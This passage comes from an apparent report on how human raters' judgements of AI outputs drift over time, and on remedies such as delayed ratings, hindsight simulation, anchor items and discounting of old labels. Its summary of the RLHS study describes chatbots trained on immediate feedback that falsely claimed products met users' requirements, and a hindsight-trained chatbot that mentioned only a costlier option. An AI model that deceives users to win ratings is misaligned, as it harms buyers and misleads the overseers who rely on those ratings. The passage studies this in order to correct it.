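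Detailed scoring sheets can also make raters more consistent with one another. Varadhan and colleagues had 20 listeners each for Hindi and Tamil count mispronunciations, odd pauses and other faults and rate qualities such as liveliness, then calculated the overall score with a formula. The standard deviation of the scores was lower than in the ordinary test, by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. A sheet for rating letters could include separate questions about whether the letter sets a deadline and whether it is polite. The rater's answer about the deadline should hardly drift, though her idea of "polite" still could.

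Neither study followed people for months, so they do not show that instructions prevent drift. The warnings and bonus that Levari and colleagues tried did not prevent it even within one session. Instructions also cannot make a rater enjoy something she has tired of. If she has tired of warm openings, she can follow a rule to ignore them, but then her ratings no longer show whether people enjoy them.

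New instructions can cause a shift in ratings, as the employer's note about generous marking did. A developer who changes the guidelines should have raters judge the same anchors just before and just after the change. If ratings of the anchors drop by half a point between the two rounds, the developer can attribute the drop to the new guidelines and correct for it separately from any slower drift.

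## Collecting ratings after a delay

A developer can wait an hour, a day or a month after someone has seen an output before asking for a rating, instead of adding reference items. OpenAI promised something similar when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, saying it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The evidence on delayed ratings comes from AI users, film viewers, hospital patients and online participants role-playing as shoppers. Studies of delayed ratings by professional AI raters are hard to find.

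### What can happen during the wait

A delay lets the contrast with recent items fade. In the interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski analysed, the previous candidate's effect had almost disappeared by the next day. Waiting can therefore correct a reference point that moved within a session, but only if the rater has not just read something else. If she scores the boiler letter the next morning after reading three excellent letters, she will compare it with those instead of the previous day's letters.

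A delay can also let novelty wear off, so that the rating reflects hedonic adaptation, but only if the person keeps using the assistant. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm AIs lost most of their early lead over twenty daily conversations. Someone who had one warm conversation and then none for four weeks would have had little chance to get used to warmth, and someone who was already bored with it might enjoy it again after the break.

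The user may also see the consequences of the response during the delay. She sends the boiler letter, and the landlord either repairs the boiler or ignores her. If her rating then changes, it may be because she has learned something she didn't know when she first rated the letter, even though her tastes and her use of the scale are the same.

Suppose she gives the letter a 6 at once and a 4 a month later. The drop does not show which of these effects caused it. A developer can separate the effect of contrast from the slower changes by asking some randomly chosen users for ratings the next morning and others after a month. Novelty and consequences are harder to separate, because people who keep using an assistant also find out how its advice worked. The developer could compare ratings of advice with ratings of jokes, which have few consequences.

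None of these delays corrects for standards that change over months. If a developer postpones a rating from January to June, the rater will judge by the standards they hold in June.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method around consequences. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, postpones the rating until after an imagined outcome:

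1. A user consults the chatbot.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
3. A language model acting as a world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needs.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the result gives feedback.

The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the chatbot cannot get a better rating by making the outcome sound better than it is. The simulation can still be wrong, but the chatbot cannot exploit its errors by persuading the user to believe them.

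Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user had a requirement and chose among three options, but only the chatbot could see a table of the options' features. The researchers collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation per task. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users and served as the judges and the world model, while the chatbots were smaller Llama models.

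They also calculated a true utility for each decision. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest television with 8K resolution costs $1,438, a user who buys it scores 1, and a user who pays $1,860 for another 8K set scores 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping task, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. The same model trained with hindsight had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, its simulations were less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12.

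Two hundred people then took part in a shopping study, each using a chatbot trained with either immediate feedback or hindsight. They rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
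| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot, because the difference of 0.05 points is well within chance and favours the chatbot that misled people.

The simulated judge is a weaker part of the evidence. In a separate study, it agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 75%. A majority vote also hides differences between individuals.

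A chatbot can also deceive an evaluator who sees the outcome of only the chosen option. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. Because that model met her requirement, she would not have learned from the outcome that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator sees full information about every option.

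The method corrects for raters not knowing how things will turn out, but it doesn't correct for adaptation. It assumes that each user's preferences are fixed, and the people in the shopping study typically finished in about five minutes, too soon to tire of anything. A developer could use the world model to simulate a user after a month of warm letters, but the model would then have to predict how fast warmth loses its appeal, which is what the developer is trying to learn.

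### Asking again after real use

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from people using AI in their own lives. Their browser extension, BITE, detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel and job applications. It prompts the user to rate each conversation straight away. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the original exchange and prompts the user for a new rating.

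Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32 and rising in 8 (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed in more conversations (54), but the changes were less one-sided, with 36 falls and 18 rises.

In interviews, participants mostly attributed their revisions to what they had done or learned since, rather than to time alone. One had fully trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed colleagues about it, and a colleague then pointed out that the employer had repealed the policy. Another raised his ratings of relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. These explanations are plausible, but in Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people also explained choices they had never made.

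The sample is too small to establish that trust usually falls. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested for changes in five qualities, and only the change in trust was significant at the usual 0.05 level. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would still be significant about 23% of the time. The test for clarity presumably compared a handful of people instead of dozens of conversations, because its p-value was 0.068 even though all 29 changes in clarity were downward. If those changes had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that all 29 would go the same way would be about four in a billion.

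The study also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without acting on the advice. If most first ratings were near the top of the 5-point scale, chance alone would lower more of them than it raised. About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, and the matching email did not prove that the user had followed any advice. The surveys may have changed people too, since one participant said the repeated questions made her more aware of how readily the AI affirmed her. The study shows that a developer can collect such ratings and gives some reasons why they change, but developers cannot use its results to correct other users' ratings.

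### Forgotten films and missing replies

People who rate something after a delay may be rating their memory of it. Bollen, Graus and Willemsen (2012) found in *Remembering the stars?* that people rate films lower the longer ago they saw them. If the same holds for conversations with an assistant, a developer who asks about this week's and last month's conversations in a single survey will see higher ratings for this week's even if the assistant hasn't improved. Asking about each conversation after the same interval avoids this. Showing raters the text again also helps, although rereading a conversation cannot bring back how it felt.

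People who judge a sequence from memory tend to give extra weight to the end, so a rating of "the past month" may mostly reflect the last few conversations. A first judgement can also alter a later one, because people tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. A rater who picked the warm letter in January may still favour it in June partly because she picked it.

Many people never give the second rating. In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations lacked one. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points in the 71 that had one. If it stayed the same in the other 111, the average fall across all 182 was only 0.15 points. A follow-up that waits for a related event will tend to miss advice that the user ignored. A general survey may miss ordinary conversations, because people may forget them and reply mainly about the very good and very bad ones.

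### Judging advice by its result

Delayed ratings also reflect luck, not just the quality of the advice. The landlord may repair the boiler because he had already booked a plumber, but the user may credit the letter. Over thousands of letters, this luck should largely average out if good and bad letters are equally likely to benefit from it.

Hindsight bias does not average out in this way. People who know an outcome tend to believe it was more predictable than it was. Suppose an assistant reasonably advises 100 users to wait a week before paying for a private repair, and five of them have a pipe burst while they wait. All five may feel that the assistant should have predicted it. If a developer trains on their complaints, the assistant may learn to add alarming warnings to sensible advice.

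In the shopping experiment this was a minor problem, because the chatbot had access to the product's features and could have told the truth. With advice about careers or health, the facts that decide the outcome may not exist yet. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their participants' revisions reflected better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias. A developer can reduce the confusion by asking raters separately how things turned out and whether the advice was reasonable given what the assistant knew. The second answer will still contain some hindsight bias, so the developer could put that question to raters who have not seen the outcome.

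### Re-rating the past by today's standard

Health researchers who compare ratings from two dates have long struggled with a problem they call response shift. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, define it as a change in what a person's self-rating means because her internal standards have changed, different parts of her life now matter more, or she has redefined what she is rating. Changed standards overlap with scale recalibration and a moving reference point, while the other two causes are closer to a change of mind.

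The then-test is a common way to measure changed standards. After rating their present health, patients rate their earlier health again by the standard they use now. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a nurse asked brain tumour patients to do this six months after surgery, and stressed that they should not try to remember and copy their old answers. The calculation is

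response shift = new rating of the past − original rating of the past

adjusted change = rating of the present − new rating of the past

Suppose a rater gave January's letter a 6 in January. In June she gives a new letter a 5 and re-rates January's letter a 4 by the same standard. If we compare only the original ratings, the letters appear to have become a point worse. With the then-test, the change in her rating of January's letter is a response shift of −2, and the difference between her two June ratings is an improvement of 1.

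For patients, the method depends on memory. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the problem with an invented dialogue. A man rates his health 5 out of 10 after prostate surgery and says that, looking back, he was a 9 six months earlier. His file shows that he gave himself a 3 at the time. He has therefore improved by two points compared with his original rating, but worsened by four compared with his new one. When the doctor reads out the old notes, he realises he had forgotten how anxious he used to be. The then-test would count the whole six-point difference between the 3 and the 9 as a changed standard, even though some of it comes from forgetting.

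Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, looked for such problems by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered seven questions before radiotherapy and again about six weeks later, followed by a then-test. The patients' standards of comparison differed in 83 cases between the two ratings made on the same day, compared with 70 between the original rating and the one six weeks later. The method depends on patients judging their past and present health by the same standard when they rate both on the same day. One woman rated her present quality of life 3 out of 7 by comparing it with her life before cancer, then rated the earlier period 7 by comparing it with the present.

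Recall was unreliable too. In just 60 of 162 answers, patients referred to the same period and described their earlier health the same way as they had originally. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria were strict and that comparing the past with the present is arguably what a then-test asks for. When they first answered, patients had also often ignored the instruction to consider a single week, so not every mismatch is a failure of memory.

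The result can depend on when researchers ask. In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, breast cancer patients looked back and rated their original general health 0.6 points lower than they had at first when asked at one follow-up, and 3.7 points lower at another. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, concludes that there is not yet a valid way to separate changed standards from faulty recall. It counts only differences of at least 10 points out of 100 as meaningful, which excludes small errors but can still let large ones through.

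Sawatzky and colleagues pooled 171 studies and estimated that a test for response shift finds one about 20% of the time. The chance was about 30% with the then-test and 14% with methods that look for changes in the statistical pattern of patients' answers. Where they could calculate the size of the shift, it averaged 0.30 standard deviations. They ignored the direction of each shift, so random error inflates this average. Shifts among people with serious illnesses may also differ from those among people who read letters.

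A developer has an advantage over a doctor here because the rater can reread January's letter, so the then-test becomes an ordinary anchor item and no longer depends on memory. Like any single anchor, it may still fail to separate recalibration from a change of taste or a change of mind. The rater must still rely on memory when the developer asks about an experience, such as how helpful the assistant seemed in the first week.

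### What to delay, and for how long

Developers can randomise the order of outputs to deal with contrast between neighbouring ones, which takes less time than waiting. A developer who needs a few ratings without much contrast can ask for them the next day, before the rater has judged anything else.

Raters can also judge some apparent consequences without waiting. The television's resolution was already in the chatbot's table, so a developer could have shown that table to the evaluators immediately. Raters can also check a false claim about a workplace policy right away if they have the time and sources. Delay is more useful when the result depends on events that have not happened yet.

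How long to wait then depends on the advice. A user can judge a recipe after dinner, but a letter to a landlord may take a few weeks to have an effect and career advice may take years. Liang and colleagues give a limit on what an evaluator can miss. If the result in each period can vary by at most R, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N periods can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

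γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 per week, the limit is 5.9 after four weeks and 2.5 after twelve. These limits assume the worst case, where everything after the cut-off goes as well as possible for one answer and as badly as possible for the other. If the boiler is working by week two and nothing else depends on the letter, there is little reason to wait longer.

Users should talk with an assistant regularly during the delay before they rate its manner. Warmth's lead in the ratings was still shrinking over the four weeks of the British trial, so a month is a reasonable minimum, but nobody knows when the lead would settle. The developer should ask users to rate that day's conversation instead of their memory of the first one.

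The developer does not have to delay every rating. Suppose he collects 10,000 immediate ratings, then asks 500 randomly chosen users to rate the same answer again after a month of use, half of them rating a warm answer and half a plain one. If ratings fall by an average of 0.6 points for warm answers and 0.1 for plain ones, the immediate ratings overstated the advantage of warmth by 0.5 points, judged by these users' later standards. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.09. If only 200 users reply, it rises to about 0.14, and the developer must also consider whether they differ from the 300 who did not.

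Delayed ratings can also be out of date by the time they arrive. If a project updates its model every week, a rating collected after six weeks applies to an answer from about six versions ago. Simulated outcomes avoid this wait, so a developer could use them for routine training and check them against a smaller number of real outcomes as they arrive.

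## Following the same raters over time and training on dated labels

If a rater gives the boiler letter a 6 in January and a 4 in June, the cause may be months of reading AI letters, new guidelines, or the assistant she uses at home. Anchor items can show that her ratings changed, but not why, because everyone on the project has lived through the same months. To isolate adaptation, a developer has to randomly assign raters different rating histories, then compare how they judge the same outputs on the same day. Google worked out how to do this for advertising over a decade ago, but published examples with people paid to rate AI outputs are hard to find.

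### How Google measured ad blindness

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. They call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured both on Google's search page.

Learning is hard to measure with the obvious method, which is to show one group of users extra ads for months and another group the usual number. The extra ads changed the number of clicks immediately, and the size of this effect varied with the season and with updates to the rest of the system. This variation could easily hide the much smaller effect of learning, and the researchers found it practically impossible to remove with statistical models.

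They solved the problem by showing both groups the same page once the treatment had ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. They also compared the groups under identical conditions before the treatment to check that the two started out alike.

This final comparison gives no results until the treatment is over, so they also showed the extra ads to a new group each day. They drew each group at random from a large pool of users who normally saw the usual page, and showed it the extra ads for only that day. On day 60, the original group had seen the extra ads for 60 days, while the new group was seeing them for the first time. Comparing the two groups every day let them track the learning as it happened.

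Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

change after t weeks = α(1 − e^(−βt))

Here α is the eventual change and β is the speed. The eventual change differed from case to case, but a single speed fitted all ten cases reasonably well.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked earlier drove the change. This also supports the method, since there is no reason to expect a flaw in how Google tracked its users to vary with ad quality. The effect was strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) describe similar experiments on a social network.

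Google's study design can be applied to ratings, but its results provide little evidence about how fast people tire of a pleasant manner. The study measured clicks, and someone who has stopped looking at ads may not think any less of a particular one. Ad blindness also comes mostly from learning what to expect.

### The same design with raters

A developer who wants to know what warm letters do to raters could begin by having everyone judge the same mixture of warm and plain letters. He would then randomly assign one group to read warm letters in their daily work for twelve weeks and another to read plain ones. Each week, both groups would judge a short set of test letters, and so would a few new people from a pool who normally do unrelated work. The results in week 12 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

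| Raters | Warm test letters | Plain test letters |
|---|---|---|
| New this week | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Twelve weeks of plain letters | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Twelve weeks of warm letters | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Twelve weeks of reading plain letters lowered both ratings by 0.2, which suggests a general change in standards or in how raters used the scale. Reading warm letters instead lowered the rating of warm letters by another 0.6 but did not further change the rating of plain letters. Everyone judged the same letters in the same week, so the season and the news cannot explain either difference.

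The month-long British trial of warm and cold AIs used random assignment but not shared test items. With shared items, the developer can also keep testing after the twelve weeks end. A reference point should move back within a session or a day once everyone reads the same mixture, whereas a lost taste for warmth should take longer to return. The speed of recovery is only a rough guide to the cause, since boredom can also pass after a short break.

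If the difference between a rater's warm and plain scores has a standard deviation of 1 across raters, the comparison between groups has a standard error of 0.1 with 200 people in each group. A change of 0.6 would be obvious, and one of 0.2 would be barely detectable. Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the treatment reduces the standard error to about 0.07 if these earlier ratings correlate at 0.7 with their later ones.

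Many of the new raters will have used an AI assistant at home before joining the project, so comparing them with long-serving raters underestimates the full effect of exposure. If the developer runs the study on users of an assistant that stores information about them, only long-term users will get answers tailored to them. The developer should therefore give everyone identical test answers, written without using that stored information.

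### Dropout and cost

People who tire of warm letters may also be the most likely to quit. Suppose half of a group of 200 come to like warmth a full point less and the other half 0.2 points less, an average drop of 0.6. If 80 of the people who tired most leave, the average drop among those who remain is 0.33, which understates the effect by nearly half. The developer can pay people to return for the final test even if they have stopped the daily work, and can check whether those who left had already begun to rate warmth lower.

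Exposure takes a long time too. Google's studies usually ran for about three months each, and Hohnhold and colleagues note that their datasets were extremely small, which is unusual at Google. If 400 raters read letters for ten minutes on each of 60 working days, they would spend 4,000 hours in total. But a project that already employs raters could avoid most of this extra time by randomly assigning raters to models for their ordinary work, and then pay extra only for the test letters.

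The developer might also stop early and extrapolate, as Google did with models that predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. If β were 0.1 a week, a third of the eventual change would have appeared after four weeks, so a drop of 0.2 by then would imply a final drop of about 0.6. But nobody has measured β for an assistant's manner, and a wrong guess would change the estimate a lot. If β were 0.3 a week, the same early drop would imply a final drop of less than 0.3.

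### Rotating raters

An employer can limit how much raters adapt by moving them to other work every few weeks. This makes ratings from different months easier to compare, because the average rater is always at about the same stage of adaptation. But it also hides the effects of long use, because no rater stays long enough to show them.

With β at 0.1, raters who each stay for four weeks have gone through only 18% of the eventual change, averaged over their stay, and raters who stay for half a year have gone through 64%. Someone who has already used the assistant every day for half a year has gone through 93%. So a project with four-week rotations mostly measures first impressions, however many labels it collects. A change in hiring can also look like drift. If the company takes on many new raters in June, the share of labels favouring warm letters will be higher than in May, although no rater's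 preferences have changed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies for annotator drift. Like rotation, calibration brings raters back to a common standard. This helps if the drift comes from recalibration, but not if raters have learned something that users will also learn.

An easier first step is to record each rater's history. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not what the rater had read before, how long she had been working or when she last took a break. With these records, an analyst can at least compare how new and experienced raters judge the same pairs, although without random assignment any difference may arise because people who like the work stay longer.

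### Giving old labels less weight

Most developers already have the dates of their labels, and some training methods use them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start by adding time to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

They do not try to learn the scores at every date. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), aims only at the scores that hold now, at time T. It works like ordinary direct preference optimisation, except that it multiplies each label's contribution to the training loss by

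γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the date of the label and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and time in weeks, last week's labels count fully, a label 20 weeks old counts 0.38, and a label a year old counts 0.07. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into the ordinary one.

Discounting makes the result noisier. If a project collects the same number of labels every week for a year, weighting them this way gives about the same precision as 34 weeks of equally weighted labels.

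Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the method's regret, which is how much worse the trained policy scores on current preferences than the best policy of its kind. The bound grows with the square root of the total change in preferences, so four times as much drift doubles it. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences are stable. The bound holds whether preferences change gradually or suddenly, but the developer must know an upper limit on the total change to choose the best γ. The proof also requires enough labels from every period, and it covers a simpler kind of policy than a full language model.

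### Drift made by switching the judge

To test NS-DPO, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on data to which they had added drift. In one dataset, the labels on questions about global issues gradually shifted from the opinions of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly in over 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. In other datasets, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain date and a different one supplied them afterward. The gap was largest, at up to 20 percentage points, when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO did about as well as the ordinary method, and it did no worse when there was no drift.

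Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

Real adaptation is likely to be much milder than these switches, and the experiments suggest that discounting would neither help nor hurt much unless many labels had changed. In one dataset the researchers also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would not know, so that labels from before the switch counted for about a hundredth or less. The experiments simulated drift by switching from Americans to Germans or from one reward model to another, so no individual rater's preferences changed. Tests of NS-DPO on people whose own preferences changed are hard to find.

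### When the newest label is the most adapted one

Discounting old labels makes sense if the newest judgement is the best guide to what users want. To see what happens when it isn't, take the earlier example, in which fresh raters choose a warm answer over a more helpful one 62% of the time and habituated raters do so 40% of the time. Suppose a project collects the same number of labels each week for a year, and its raters are fresh for the first 32 weeks and habituated for the last 20.

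| | Share of weight from the last 20 weeks | Warm answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 38% | 54% |
| Discounted with γ = 0.95 | 69% | 47% |

The discount reverses the result, so the policy now learns to prefer the helpful answer. This is an improvement for people who use the assistant as much as the raters do, but a mistake for someone who opens it twice a month, because she would still choose the warm answer most of the time. The developer cannot determine from the dates alone which case applies.

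If the raters' standards have risen and nothing else has changed, the rise largely cancels out within each comparison, so discounting older comparisons loses precision and corrects little. With thumbs-up labels, discounting would reduce the contradictions between January and June, but only by giving June's stricter standard more weight.

A label's date is also a poor substitute for the rater's exposure. When a company's raters stay for years, the newest labels come from the most adapted people. But a company that rotates its raters monthly gets its newest labels from people about as new to the task as those who gave the oldest, so discounting labels by date does little to correct for adaptation.

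The experiments with NS-DPO could not reveal this weakness because the correct test answers also came from the final reward model or country. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. They add that the method could aim at another date by discounting labels on both sides of it, so a developer who trusted January's raters could aim at January. The developer would still have to decide which month to trust, which the next section discusses.

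### Preferences that change in steps

A smooth discount also assumes that labels go out of date gradually. Preferences sometimes change all at once, as when someone starts a demanding job and wants shorter answers from that day on. The discount then gives too much weight to a label about answer length from the week before the job, and it may give too little to a year-old label about something else.

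*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides rare data on how people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about 52 everyday preferences, such as food, planning and risk. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after. The event took place and the ratings were complete in 470 cases. In 17.5% of these, between two and five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a 7-point scale.

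These were real people going about their own lives, but they were not rating AI outputs. The 17.5% also includes some large changes that followed an event but would have happened without it, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Ratings made around the time of planned events that didn't happen would be a useful comparison.

An assistant that acts for one person can learn from its mistakes that the person's preferences have suddenly changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study an agent that keeps notes on its user's preferences. It can ask a question before acting if its notes leave it unsure, and it can receive a correction afterward. They prove that if the user's preferences switch and the agent never uses corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The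 agent doesn't ask because its outdated notes don't leave it unsure. For example, Coke is in its notes, and nothing in the request reveals that the user now wants Sprite. An agent that updates its notes after the first mistake following each switch makes at most about one mistake per switch, so it would make at most about four mistakes in 1,000 tasks with four switches.

In tests with simulated users, the researchers let agents learn one set of preferences, then replaced it with another and let them learn again. On household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions beforehand then succeeded 35.7% of the time, less often than an agent with no memory (44.8%). The agent that learned only from corrections succeeded 68.3% of the time, and the agent that used both succeeded 68.8% of the time. Outdated notes did less harm in online shopping, where the agent that only asked questions succeeded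 56.0% of the time and the one without memory 27.0%. Corrections still helped there, raising success to 66.9% alone and 70.3% with questions.

The proof assumes that preferences stay constant between switches, that the agent's information is otherwise unambiguous and that a correction reveals the right action. These assumptions are reasonable for drinks, but less so for a user who tires of an assistant's warmth, because no single answer is wrong and she may never complain. She may not even know why the assistant has become slightly irritating. If she gives feedback later, it may reflect what she has learned or just her mood that day. Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately built their system of repeated ratings without deciding which rating is correct.

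### Modelling the rater's state

Instead of discounting labels by age, a developer can include the rater's exposure in the model. Koren did something similar when he estimated how each Netflix user's generosity and tastes changed. For warmth, a simple version would be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − c × h × (w(A) − w(B)))

Here w is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one, h is how habituated the rater is, from 0 to 1, and c is how much value warmth loses as h goes from 0 to 1. The developer calculates h from records of what the rater has read and estimates the scores and c from the labels. In the running example, the warm answer's value falls from 1.5 to 0.6, so c is 0.9. The model keeps every label at full weight and also makes predictions for partly habituated raters. Half-habituated raters, for example, would pick the warm answer 51% of the time. The developer can then choose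 a value of h to train for, or use different values for new and long-standing users.

This works only if habituation varies independently of everything else. If all the raters start on the same Monday, h rises with the calendar, and the model will attribute to habituation anything else that changed over those months. Randomly assigning raters to warm or plain letters breaks that link, so the panel supplies the data needed to fit the model. As with matched anchors, the developer also has to know which quality people have tired of.

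Another approach is to infer a rater's current preferences from her recent choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that does this from a few comparisons, without retraining. The choices alone do not determine her preferences, but the paper shows mathematically that response times can supply the missing information, because they reveal how strong a preference is. However, raters followed for months get faster with practice, and a model that does not account for this could overestimate the strength of their preferences. Recent choices also reflect the rater's present state, so if the assistant is meant for people who are still fresh, the method needs examples from people like them.

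Current language models are not good at inferring such changes from conversation. Li and colleagues generated six-month histories for simulated users whose preferences changed after a life event. The users mentioned the event but did not state their new preference. Each question offered five answers, and the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. On 200 of these questions, GPT-6 Astra chose the answer that fitted the user's current preference 28.5% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon did so 63.5% of the time. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. An explicit record of a person's state may therefore help more than a longer history, although these users were simulated and their preferences changed abruptly.

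*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that longitudinal data can reveal whether and how preferences change, but that most systems described as adaptive do not track preferences over time. A panel with both fresh and long-exposed raters would also let a developer compare training methods fairly. The developer could train one reward model on equally weighted labels, one with older labels discounted, and one that takes the raters' exposure as an input, then test each on the two groups separately. If habituation is the main cause of drift, discounting should improve predictions for the long-exposed raters and worsen them for the fresh ones. If the world has changed for everyone, discounting should improve predictions for both groups.

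## Which judgement should count when a rater's view has changed

To correct a later rating, a developer needs another judgement as the target, and the rater's earlier one isn't automatically right. A user who enjoyed flattery in January but sees through it by June has probably become a better judge. But a rater can also read so many good letters that another one bores her, and then she has probably become a worse judge. If she instead marks down a letter about a boiler because it sets no deadline, she has learned something. The rating falls in all three cases, and the developer has to decide whether to undo the change or follow it.

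### Kidney choices that changed within days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied how often moral judgements change and whether people's choices reveal why. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, typically about two days apart. They were members of the public and were not rating AI outputs.

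On average, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Someone who tossed a coin would do so only 34% to 38% of the time, because their most common answer is identified afterwards. On the least stable pairs, people therefore departed from their most common answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

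To find out whether people's rules had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. It estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs, and split people at the median on both measures:

| | Steady model | Changing model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
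| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The spread of each person's weight across the eight facts distinguishes simplified rules from random variation. If w is the share of weight on a fact, the spread is the sum of −w × ln(w) over all eight facts. It is 0 for someone who looks at one fact and 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight equally. Among people with steady answers, the spread fell from session to session, so they were relying on fewer facts. Among people with changing answers but a steady model, it hardly changed, which suggests that they kept a complicated rule and applied it inconsistently. People whose answers and models were both unstable had the widest spread, and the facts that mattered most to them kept changing.

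That last pattern could still be noise. Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so a person with fixed weights who answers somewhat randomly will also appear to change them. The prediction errors are better evidence, because random answers should make someone equally hard to predict every day, whereas a real change makes an old model less accurate over time. For the people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session got significantly worse as more questions went by. Overall error rates were also higher for these people than for the most stable group, by 5 percentage points with a language model trained on everyone's choices and 16 points with Bradley–Terry models trained on each person separately.

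Raters' choices alone do not show which changes a developer should follow. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, which would make their early answers better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Both explanations predict the same choices, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

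Ratings of AI answers have the same limitation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the written feedback on conversations about values or controversial topics in PRISM, the public dataset of ratings. Only 11.4% of this feedback gave agreement with the user's values as a reason for the preference. A developer who treated these choices as votes on values would mostly learn about the general quality of the answers. The developer could ask raters to explain why whenever they change their answer to a repeated pair, but Wu's experiment with swapped answers is a reason to treat such explanations with caution.

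### Four judgements of one warm assistant

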